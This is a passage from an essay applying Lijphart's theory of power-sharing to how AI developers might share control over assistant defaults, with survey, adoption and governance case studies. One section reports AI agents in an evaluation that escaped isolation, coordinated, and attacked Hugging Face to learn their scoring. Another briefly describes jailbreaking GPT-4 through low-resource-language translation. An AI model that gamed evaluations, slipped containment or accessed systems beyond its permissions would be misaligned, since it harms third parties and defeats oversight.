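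That leaves attachment to the product, which can be strong. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than their AI chatbots. Zarinah Agnew, the organization's research director, writes that nearly one person in five considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. More than one in ten would personally consider one if AI became advanced enough.

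Trusting a chatbot creates no bond with its other users. Members of a church see one another and may help each other move house, whereas a chatbot user usually doesn't know who else uses it. Attachment to a chatbot can even make compromise harder. The people who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o in 2025 wanted that particular model and its way of talking, so they would have found it harder than indifferent users to accept a change that another group needed.

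The economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyalty makes unhappy customers complain before they leave. Those complaints could give a developer time to fix the problem. But power-sharing requires customers to accept losses for the sake of other customers, which is different from complaining to the company.

For most users of a commercial assistant, none of the three attachments is both widely shared enough and strong enough to meet the condition. Small communities that build and run a model together may be exceptions, since their members know one another and the project could fail if they fell out.

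### What international surveys measure

Global Dialogues is the most ambitious attempt to follow world opinion on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Every other month, the organization asks a sample meant to represent the world about a new topic. Participants answer through an AI-assisted interface that also collects their reasons.

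One round concerned AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half of the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and that most held the builders primarily accountable, ahead of users and regulators. An eighth round, on how to share the wealth that AI creates, included 1,041 people in 64 countries, according to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

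That is an average of about 16 people per country. Even a random sample of 16 has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion in any one country, let alone in the religious groups within it. Across the seven earlier rounds, the average was only about 90 people per country. The design is reasonable for estimating world opinion, but it can't show whether Indian Muslims and Indian Hindus both belong to an apparent worldwide majority.

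Surveys by the polling company Ipsos have larger national samples. The 2025 round covered about 23,000 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses these surveys to track opinion from 2022 to 2025 and finds that optimism about AI grew in many countries, though unevenly.

*Plural Voice Attribution* (2026), a research log that summarizes the previous year's Stanford index, reports that the share of people who thought AI more beneficial than harmful in 2024 ranged from 83 percent in China and 80 percent in Indonesia to 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. The worldwide figure was 55 percent, up from 52 percent in 2022. Ipsos warns that its online interviews produce samples that are more urban and educated than the population in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

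Neither project measures loyalty, because both ask people about AI and not about one another. If 90 percent of people in every country wanted assistants to be honest, that would be useful to a developer, but it would not show whether those people would make concessions to each other where they disagree.

A better survey would test whether respondents would give something up to keep a common assistant. It could ask people who want an assistant to condemn abortion whether they would accept a balanced answer so that people on the other side could keep using the same assistant. It could then offer them a separate assistant that gave the answer they preferred. If most took it, that would show they had no real attachment to a common one.

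Butenschøn reports that the philosopher Brian Barry raised a similar point about countries. Barry thought power-sharing suits religious and class disputes, in which people argue over how to run the country. In ethnic disputes, they may argue over whether it should be one country at all, which leaves much less to negotiate. Separate assistants are much simpler to set up than separate states, so AI users could easily end up arguing over whether to share an assistant at all.

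### When a danger unites a society

Lijphart's other condition requires a danger that comes from outside the society and that every segment sees as a common danger. Knappskog writes explicitly that an external threat creates solidarity if all the segments perceive it as a threat. In 1977 Lijphart treated this condition as a benefit of being a small country, because small states often feel vulnerable beside powerful neighbors. By 1985 he listed it as a separate condition.

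The small European democracies fit the condition fairly well. Cobb points out that all four classic cases began or strengthened power-sharing during an international emergency. Austria's parties formed their coalition while the Allies occupied the country, and they preferred cooperation to a longer occupation. Socialists entered the Belgian government during the First World War and the Swiss government during the Second. The Dutch completed their settlement in 1917, while armies were fighting just across the border.

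Timing alone is weak evidence, though. The Dutch government set up its commission on school funding at the end of 1913, months before the war, so fear of invasion can't have started the negotiations, but it may have helped the parties finish them. Austria's coalition lasted eleven years after the occupation ended in 1955, so other things must have been sustaining it by then.

Switzerland is a better test because it faced a European war twice and reacted differently each time. In the First World War, many German-speaking Swiss sympathized with Germany and many French-speaking Swiss with France, and relations between them became so bad that people spoke of a ditch dividing the country. In the Second World War, nearly everyone, including most German speakers, saw Nazi Germany as a danger. Switzerland was just as small and surrounded in 1914 as in 1940, but by 1940 the segments feared the same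 country.

An enemy can also deliberately treat the segments differently. When Germany occupied Belgium in the First World War, it made the university in Ghent Dutch-speaking, as Flemish nationalists had long demanded. In the Second World War, it released many Flemish prisoners of war but kept most of the Walloons. Most Belgians resented the occupation, but these favors left bitter arguments about who had collaborated.

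### Lebanon's outside conflicts

Lebanon shows how badly a divided society can fare when outside conflicts line up with its internal divisions. Its National Pact of 1943 divided the top offices and, as Fakhoury notes in *Debating Lebanon's Power-Sharing*, gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. Under the pact, Christian leaders also agreed to stop looking to France for protection, and Muslim leaders agreed not to seek union with Syria or a larger Arab state.

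This part of the bargain came under strain in the 1950s, when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, called for Arab unity. Many Lebanese Muslims admired him, while Lebanon's Christian president, Camille Chamoun, leaned toward the West. Fighting broke out in 1958, and the United States sent marines at Chamoun's request.

The Palestinian question did more lasting damage. By the late 1960s, Palestinian fighters were attacking Israel from southern Lebanon, and in 1969 the Lebanese army's commander signed an agreement that let them continue. Israel retaliated inside Lebanon. Many Muslims blamed Israel and thought Lebanon had a duty to support the Palestinians, while many Christians blamed the fighters, whom they regarded as a foreign army dragging the country into war. The Israeli raids were an external threat to Lebanon, but they made the two sides angrier with each other.

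Lebanon's civil war began in 1975 and lasted fifteen years, during which Syria and Israel sent in troops. Lijphart writes in a note to the India article that an international crisis can explain much of the collapse. The political scientist Richard Dekmejian, whom Cobb cites, concluded that a power-sharing country needs stable relations with its neighbors to keep outsiders from interfering.

Lebanon's own institutions were also partly to blame. Christians kept their six-to-five advantage long after they had probably become a minority, and Muslims would have resented this even without Palestinian fighters in the country. The Ta'if Accords, which ended the war, replaced that advantage with equal numbers. Still, the outside conflicts made it much harder for leaders to deal with the grievance peacefully.

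India had a milder version of the problem. The 1962 war with China could unite the country because no large Indian community identified with China. Lijphart writes that the wars with Pakistan could have inflamed tensions between Hindus and Muslims but didn't. A threat is a much less reliable source of unity when it comes from a country with ties to one of the segments.

### Whether AI is a common external threat

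The best evidence that AI might be a common external threat comes from the summer and fall of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

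AI agents that break into computers to improve their scores threaten people of any religion or nationality. They could as easily attack a Catholic hospital as a Chinese bank, and neither institution could protect itself by winning an argument with the other.

Some powerful people reacted as if the danger were common. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI. The American announcement also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Governments that compete this hard usually set up such a channel only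 if both see some risk in going without it.

The danger in July was internal, since OpenAI had trained the agents and was running the test. In Lijphart's cases, leaders joined forces against a foreign state, whereas here the company that would host any negotiation over an assistant's behavior was also the source of the danger.

A developer is arguably an outsider from the users' point of view. Austria's parties cooperated against an occupation that had authority over their country, and user groups might likewise unite against a company that has authority over their assistant. So the first half of the condition could hold for some coalitions of users. But such a coalition would mostly want laws, inspections or a pause in development, and its members could demand these together without discussing how the assistant should talk about abortion.

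The second half of the condition is harder to meet. In the Pew survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. These answers cover everything from lost jobs to fake videos, so they are a poor guide to fear of catastrophe. Better evidence is scarce. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* collects 1,785 survey questions, but its group of questions on concern about extinction from AI covers only one country, and its group on the perceived risk of extinction covers two. Agreement was 54 percent in the first group and 28 percent in the second, which suggests the result depends heavily on the wording.

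Governments also disagree about where the danger lies. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the split in that summer's diplomacy. The September agreement was a step toward cooperation, but Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Four days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

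People who think the worst outcome is the rival country getting the most powerful AI first may see an incident like the one in July as a reason to move faster, while others will see it as a reason to stop. Similarly, in Lebanon, the same raid led Christians and Muslims to opposite conclusions.

Developers are also involved in the rivalry. Cobb recommends neutrality for power-sharing countries because segments tend to take sides over foreign policy. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such work may be justified, but it gives users in countries that fear the American military a reason to see those companies as part of the threat.

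Lijphart's condition of a common external threat might hold best for an assistant built for a small country with a dangerous neighbor. Taiwan's government has funded a language model, TAIDE, partly so that Taiwanese users wouldn't have to rely on models that reflect Beijing's views. But Taiwan's main political parties disagree about how to deal with China and accuse each other of making the danger worse, so even a threat that everyone can see may divide people over the response.

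### Whether fear of catastrophe helps with everyday defaults

If almost everyone came to fear an AI catastrophe, they would have a strong reason to agree on measures that make it less likely, such as limits on what agents can do without permission. It is much less clear why that fear would make them more flexible about religion, sex or politics.

The Cold War is a helpful comparison. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Both feared nuclear war and cooperated to avoid it. They still disagreed about religion and free speech as much as before, because neither had to give way on those subjects to make nuclear war less likely.

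Danger had a wider effect in countries like Austria because the segments needed a working state to deal with it. If Socialists and Catholics had fought over schools until the government collapsed, both would have been weaker against the occupying powers. Each side therefore needed the other's cooperation and could ask for concessions on schools in return for its own.

For AI users, the danger from escaping models is not connected to disputes over what an assistant says. Whether people settle an argument over how an assistant describes contraception doesn't affect how easily agents can escape a test. A church can't offer to help contain dangerous models in exchange for a better answer about its doctrine, because the developer doesn't need its help.

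Fear could even add to the disputes. A developer trying to catch people planning an attack might monitor conversations more closely and report more of them to the police. Users who trust their government may find this sensible, but members of a religious minority that the government persecutes would have good reason to object, no matter how much they feared a catastrophe.

The connection would be stronger if containing dangerous AI required laws that only a broad coalition could pass. Religious conservatives and secular liberals might then need each other's votes, and either group could make its support depend on how assistants discuss sex or religion. That would be a bargain of the Dutch kind, but the groups would make it in a legislature, where they have votes to trade, and the developer would have to accept the result as law.

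## Measuring equality between groups and the size of the population

Lijphart probably gave so much weight to equality between segments partly because a legislature that bargains over religion also sets taxes, and so faces fights over redistribution. Unequal bargaining power is probably another reason.

Suppose two groups can produce 100 by cooperating, and each could get 30 alone. Cooperation adds 40, and if they split that gain evenly, each ends up with 50. Now suppose one group is richer and could get 50 alone, while the poorer group could get only 10. Cooperation still adds 40, but an even split of the gain leaves them with 70 and 30. Both groups gain 20, yet the poorer group's leaders have to defend an outcome that gives their followers less than half of what the others get.

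Unequal segments can still share power. *Making Power-Sharing Work* (Schneckener, 2000) compares six European attempts and counts two as successes, Belgium and the Italian province of South Tyrol. Flanders is richer than Wallonia, but Belgium's regions now run most economic policy themselves, so there is less to fight over nationally. Social security is still national, though, and Flemish nationalists have long wanted to split it. In South Tyrol, German speakers are about two thirds of the population, but the Italian-speaking minority had dominated public employment for decades. Greater equality followed power-sharing there, after a 1976 law required the province to raise German speakers' share of some 25,000 public jobs until it matched their share of the population.

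Inequality works somewhat differently with AI. If a developer improves its assistant's Yoruba, English speakers lose almost nothing, so Yoruba speakers' main dispute is with the developer over its budget. Groups are more likely to clash over the assistant's default behavior. A cautious assistant that refuses to discuss drug doses is a small nuisance to someone in London who can call a pharmacist, but someone in rural Malawi may have nobody else to ask. The two users could share a religion and still want opposite rules, because only one of them can easily get the answer elsewhere.

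### Inequality between groups and between people

Lijphart's condition concerns inequality between segments, which can be large or small even when inequality between individuals stays the same. Suppose eight people have incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If the first four belong to one segment and the last four to another, the segments' average incomes are 2.5 and 6.5. If instead one segment has the incomes 1, 4, 5 and 8 and the other has 2, 3, 6 and 7, both averages are 4.5.

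The eight incomes have a variance of 5.25 in both arrangements. In the first, the variance between the group averages is 4, so group membership accounts for 76 percent of the inequality, compared with none in the second. The second arrangement has just as many poor people, but a leader can't blame their poverty on the other group.

There is some evidence that the gap between groups is the more dangerous one. In a 2011 study of civil wars around the world, Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch found that ethnic groups much richer or much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight the state. Civil war is far worse than a failed negotiation, so the study supports Lijphart only indirectly.

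Lijphart relied on the same distinction when he rated India favorably. He used literacy as a measure of development and reported that rural Hindus and Muslims had very similar rates. In the cities, about two thirds of Hindus could read, compared with half of Muslims. He thought the differences within each community were much larger than those between them.

A measure of access to power would have made India look less equal. In 2006 an Indian government committee led by the judge Rajindar Sachar reported that Muslims were about 13 percent of the population but held only 3 percent of posts in the country's top civil service. Two groups can be nearly equal in literacy but very unequal in access to power, and access to power may matter more for bargaining.

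### What the figures for AI show

Income is the easiest measure to find and the least specific. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is about 0.3 percent of economic output per person in the United States and 9 percent in India. But this comparison doesn't account for how companies adjust their prices. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and that November it began giving new subscribers a free year. The comparison also leaves out people whose employers pay and the many who make do with a free version.

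Adoption figures better reflect what people do. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in each of 147 economies. The estimates come from anonymized data on the use of Microsoft products, adjusted for differences in device access and mobile use. Adoption is strongly correlated with GDP. The figures below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), which use this measure to compare the richer Global North with the Global South.

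| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

In the second half of 2025, AI adoption rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South, which Microsoft describes as growing nearly twice as fast in the North. Relative to starting levels, adoption in both grew by just under 8 percent. The gap widened by both measures in early 2026, though only slightly in proportional terms.

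The North–South gap also explains very little of the variation in who uses AI. Worldwide adoption in the second half of 2025 was 16.3 percent, which implies the North has about 21 percent of the working-age population. With a gap of 10.6 percentage points, the variance between the two groups is 0.21 × 0.79 × 0.106², or about 0.0019, while the total variance is 0.163 × 0.837, or about 0.136. Living in the North or the South therefore accounts for around 1.4 percent of the variation, mainly because most people in both groups don't use AI.

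It would be a mistake to rely on this result, though it would be favorable by the reasoning Lijphart applied to India. A politician in Nairobi can accurately complain that people in rich countries are 75 percent more likely to use AI, whatever the variance is. The two halves also hide much larger differences between countries. Microsoft puts adoption at 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the United States, while its *AI Diffusion Report* finds rates below 10 percent in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia.

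Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft's coverage is limited. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

Anthropic's Economic Index better measures how much people use AI, though it covers only Claude. The September 2025 edition divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. The United States scored 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On that measure, the average working-age American used Claude about 13 times as much as the average working-age Indian. A few heavy users could account for much of that difference.

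Neither source breaks its figures down by religion. Religious segments would probably look more equal than countries do, because Christians live in both Switzerland and the Congo, and Muslims in both Bangladesh and the Emirates, the country with the highest adoption. Most residents of the Emirates are foreigners, so its figure doesn't describe a single community.

### Performance by language

Language groups differ in how well AI works for them as well as in how many of their members use it. Microsoft finds lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little text for training models, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. In early 2026, adoption sped up most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to models getting better at Asian languages. If that is right, developers can reduce this inequality by improving models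 in more languages, without waiting for incomes to rise.

MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark by Weihao Xuan and colleagues, contains the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages. The researchers tested 36 models and found score gaps of up to 24.3 percentage points between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. Stronger models do better. On another translated exam, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, reached about 97 percent of its English score in Hindi, 90 percent in Swahili and 80 percent in Yoruba. Newer models may have narrowed the gaps.

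An exam score is a limited guide to whether the groups are equal in norm-setting. The questions were first written in English, so they don't test whether an assistant understands how a Yoruba family would discuss a divorce. They also don't test whether the assistant follows its own rules in every language. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer many harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. That model is long out of date, but a similar weakness would make a negotiated default less valuable to some groups. Zulu speakers, for example, could negotiate a concession and then find that the assistant often ignored it in Zulu.

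### Why a small population should help

In his 1977 book, Lijphart argued that leaders in a small country are more likely to know one another personally. He also thought small states had fewer decisions to make, partly because many stayed out of international politics.

The classic cases were small. The Netherlands had fewer than 7 million people when its parties settled the school dispute in 1917, and Cyprus had fewer than 600,000 at independence. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 180 times the Dutch population of 1917.

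That ratio exaggerates the difficulty, because the number of leaders doesn't have to grow with the number of followers. If each representative can keep in touch with 100 people, three layers of representatives can cover 1 million people, four can cover 100 million, and five can cover 10 billion. The Dutch would have needed four layers and ChatGPT's users would need five. One extra layer would hardly make the problem unmanageable. The bigger problem is that ChatGPT's users would have to build or borrow every layer, whereas Dutch Catholics already had parishes, unions and a party to serve as theirs.

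Personal acquaintance is harder to scale. A Dutch party leader could meet all his rivals in The Hague in one afternoon, and they all spoke Dutch. A Thai abbot, a Nigerian bishop and a Brazilian trade unionist can meet at a conference, but they are unlikely to have served on the same committees for twenty years.

The number of decisions could make power-sharing easier or harder. AI norm-setting involves no army, budget or foreign policy, so its agenda is much narrower than a government's. But a global assistant works under a hundred countries' laws, and one question about divorce can need a different answer in each. Developers also replace their models often. The Dutch settlement took about four years, which is several generations of AI models, so leaders who took that long might reach agreement after the model they were discussing had gone out of use.

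### India as the reply on size

India is the best reason not to give up on power-sharing at this scale. It had about 361 million people at its 1951 census and 900 million when Lijphart wrote about it in 1996. Lijphart calls it "a perfectly and thoroughly consociational system during its first two decades" (from independence in 1947 to the late 1960s).

His case rests heavily on the Congress Party, which led the independence movement and then governed. Congress never won a majority of the popular vote in a parliamentary election, but the voting system gave it majorities of seats, and its cabinets included ministers from the main religious, linguistic and regional groups. The Indian political scientist Rajni Kothari described it as a party of consensus in the political center, with smaller parties on every side that pressured it to change course whenever it moved too far from public opinion.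 Most of the bargaining that took place between parties in the Netherlands happened within Congress in India.

Federalism also mattered a great deal. The British had drawn India's provinces with little regard for language. Congress had organized its own branches by language since 1921, but once in power its leaders, including the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, feared that linguistic states would pull the country apart. Public pressure changed their minds. In 1953 the government split Madras into a Tamil-speaking and a Telugu-speaking state, and in 1956 it redrew much of the country's map by language. Lijphart reports that most observers came to regard the policy as a success.

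Critics dispute that this was power-sharing. *Power Sharing in the World's Largest Democracy* (Adeney and Swenden, 2019) reviews their objections. Steven Wilkinson argued in a 2000 article that every cabinet included minority ministers but kept them out of positions of real power. Under Nehru, the lowest castes and the tribal groups held only a tenth of the senior government posts that their quota promised them. India also abolished reserved parliamentary seats for religious minorities, and many states banned the slaughter of cows despite Muslim objections. Ian Lustick added that the minority ministers were tokens who didn't represent their communities.

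The cabinet figures that Adeney and Swenden compiled give the critics some support. From 1952 to 1957, the eastern states' share of cabinet posts was 12 percentage points below their share of the population, and the central states' share was 10 points above. These gaps are smaller than they sound, because one minister in a cabinet of twenty is 5 points. The imbalance is clearer for religion. Hindus are about 80 percent of the population but have held more than 90 percent of the posts in recent cabinets, and Muslims have been the most underrepresented group since the 1990s.

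Lustick's point about tokens is probably the most damaging objection to Lijphart's account of the Nehru years, since token representatives can't bargain for their segment. It does less to weaken India as evidence about population size. Wilkinson thought India became more consociational after Nehru, and Adeney and Swenden describe how regional parties joined national coalitions from the 1990s and used their position to protect their states. India's population passed 1 billion during that period. In either period, a very large country shared power to some degree and remained a democracy.

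A user base as large as India's population lacks most of what made this possible. The conflicts that Weiner described could stay local because each Indian state had an elected government to deal with them. A dispute over which language schools used in Tamil Nadu went first to politicians in Madras. If Tamil users dislike an assistant's answers, their complaint goes to the same company as everyone else's, and a change to the shared default affects users in Texas too. A developer could offer separate settings for each region, but no legislature would back them and no local politician's career would depend on keeping them.

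Even India's states had limited protection, because the constitution let the central government dismiss a state government in an emergency and rule the state directly. Lijphart counts ten uses of this power before the end of 1967 and 66 from 1968 to early 1989, often for party advantage.

AI users also have nothing like the early Congress Party, which had local branches, internal elections and a shared history of resisting British rule. The later Congress is a closer match for what developers do now. After Indira Gandhi became prime minister in 1966, she suspended the party's internal democracy. The party still included people from every major group, but the leadership, rather than the members, increasingly chose them. A company that invites a bishop, an imam and a humanist to comment on a draft can achieve the same variety, but it also chooses who represents each group.

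## Judging the developer's position as unelected ruler

Dutch party leaders could carry out the bargains they made because together they controlled parliament. If they failed to agree, nobody above them settled the matter. An AI developer, by contrast, can consult the leaders of every group and still release the model it had already planned.

None of Lijphart's nine conditions covers whether the developer has to follow what the segments' leaders agree. A user base could have four segments of equal size and wealth, with leaders long used to compromise, and the developer could still ignore their agreements. Lijphart didn't need such a condition because the segments' leaders already govern in his definition, but with AI we have to check whether they would govern anything.

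### Four tests of authority

Four questions cover most of what we need to know:

- Who sets the agenda? A group that can only answer the developer's questions can't raise the one it cares about most.
- Who defines the groups and chooses their representatives?
- Does a joint decision bind the developer?
- Who can end the arrangement, and what would ending it cost them?

The Dutch schools commission of 1913 does fairly well on all four. The government chose the subject, but the parties could have stayed away, and each picked its own members. The commission couldn't bind parliament, but the parties on it had the votes to pass what they agreed on. Once the bargain was in the constitution, no party could undo it alone.

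Consultations by AI companies tend to fail the tests on agenda and binding force, according to Claudia Chwalisz, head of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. In a speech summarized in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argued that the companies exclude key questions and treat the answers as advice. She also asked whether a process can ever oversee the organization that commissioned it.

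### Grading the transfer of power

A developer has several options between deciding alone and handing over the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six Democracy Levels, an idea taken partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The examples here apply the paper's definitions to an assistant's default on abortion.

| Level | What the developer hands over | Example |
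|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff write the default |
| L1 | Nothing, but it asks for advice when it wants to | Staff write the default after reading a citizens' panel's recommendations |
| L2 | The drafting | The panel writes the default, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| L3 | The decision | The panel's default takes effect if it is technically and legally feasible |
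| L4 | The choice of when to decide | Each new model automatically triggers a binding panel |
| L5 | The design of the process | Democratic bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

Power-sharing in Lijphart's sense starts at about L3, because below that the developer can always overrule the groups. A developer can be at different levels on different subjects. It might let a panel decide how the assistant discusses religion but keep decisions about weapons to itself.

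Ovadya and colleagues rate the quality of the process separately from its level. They ask, for example, whether participants represent the public and understand the issue, because a binding decision by a badly informed panel could be worse than none. They also ask whether the developer has promised to follow the result and whether it can bind itself, technically or legally, to do so. A cartel of bishops and union leaders could therefore hold a lot of power and still score poorly as a democratic process, a weakness that Lijphart's grand coalitions shared.

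They put Anthropic's 2023 experiment with Polis at L1, although Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. The experiment could have reached L2 if Anthropic had said in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them.

A level describes an arrangement as it stands, not how long it will last. A process can meet the definition of L3 even if it binds the developer for only two years. Who can end the arrangement is therefore a separate question, and Facebook's experience is a good reason to ask it early.

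### Facebook's user votes

Early in 2009, Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users accused it of claiming permanent rights over their photos and posts. Facebook (2009) responded by offering them a vote on its governing documents. The company would publish proposed changes, take comments, and hold a vote if enough people commented. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) reports that the threshold was 7,000 substantive comments. The result would be binding if more than 30 percent of active users voted. The company would still decide when and how to launch products.

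Facebook held three votes.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the new documents |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the new documents |

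Turnout fell far below the threshold in all three votes, and Facebook's rules let it choose whether to follow the results. In 2009, when voters agreed with the company, it said it would disregard the threshold and accept the result as valid, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported. In June 2012, when voters rejected its proposals, it declared the result advisory, according to the statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. It did the same in December, when voters rejected proposals that included abolishing voting.

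Facebook had more than a billion users by the end of 2012, so a binding vote would have needed over 300 million voters, about 450 times as many as took part. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, thought the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet.

A turnout threshold is especially hard on minorities. If Facebook's users had had the same religious makeup as the world in 2020, every Christian on the site could have voted against a change and, with nobody else voting, turnout would still have been just under the 30 percent needed to make the vote binding. Lijphart's mutual veto lets a group with 10 percent of the population block something vital to it, but under Facebook's rule a group of that size could only give advice on its own, even if every member voted the same way.

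Facebook had reasons for ending the votes. Its communications chief argued that the trigger rewarded the number of comments over their quality (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). Comments had also achieved more than votes. By June 2012 Facebook had processed over 150,000 of them and made dozens of substantive changes in response (Schrage, 2012, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*). It is also hard to argue that fewer than one user in a thousand should bind the rest. Unions and churches with members on the site might have raised turnout, but probably not to 300 million.

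Facebook's system came close to L4 on paper, because enough comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but it was L1 in practice. Facebook's abolition of the vote is more worrying than the low turnout, because the company didn't need anyone's consent. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) announced both the final result and the company's decision to go ahead.

### Meta's Oversight Board

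Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later tried giving power to experts. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company, has heard appeals against decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can decline the Board's recommendations for changing its rules.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, rate the Oversight Board's rulings on posts at L4 and its policy advisory opinions at L1. They also point out that Meta didn't design the Board to represent the public. Its members are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians who sit as individuals, so no church or party can replace a member who lets it down.

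A case from September 2026 involved both kinds of power. Meta had left up a video that used AI to make a Scottish politician appear to say something about refugees that the politician had never said. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to take the video down. The Board also recommended that Meta broaden its rules on manipulated images and use signs of AI manipulation when deciding which complaints are urgent. Meta has 60 days to respond but doesn't have to accept the recommendations.

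The Oversight Board's recommendations do influence Meta. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* says Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 of them. But that figure counts a small wording change the same as a major policy change. In January 2025 Meta abandoned its American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that the Board criticized Meta that April for acting "hastily". By then the new rules had been in force for months.

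Meta also decides how much money the Board gets. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In the spring of 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, according to Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, so Meta can't take back what it has paid, but it can decline to pay more.

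Meta's Oversight Board has wanted for some time to work for other companies too, which would make it less dependent on Meta. As of April 2026, Meta had declined to allow this, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. An AI developer that wanted to submit its assistant's answers to the Board would therefore need Meta's cooperation.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

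OpenAI's main attempt to let the public influence its Model Spec gave participants much less power than the Oversight Board has over posts. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking.

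Participants ranked answers rather than voting on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document, and the two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered. The reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They worried, among other things, that a permissive rule might let someone manipulate people on a large scale, a danger participants couldn't see from ranking a few answers. OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which customers can't override. It didn't ask participants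 whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI chose the prompts for the exercise, recruited individuals rather than groups, made the final decisions and can decide whether to repeat it. The company was open about most of this, and its list of limitations included doubts about the legitimacy of such an automated process. It also suggested that future work could produce several defaults for people with different values. That would be a step toward Lijphart's segmental autonomy, though OpenAI would still be granting the autonomy.

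The reviewers' worry about manipulation is a fair argument against simply moving to L3, because a developer can see patterns of misuse that a panel can't. But L2 would deal with much of that worry, because the developer could keep a veto and commit in advance to the grounds for using it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken that step since, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as a way of collecting public feedback.

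### South Africa's 1983 constitution

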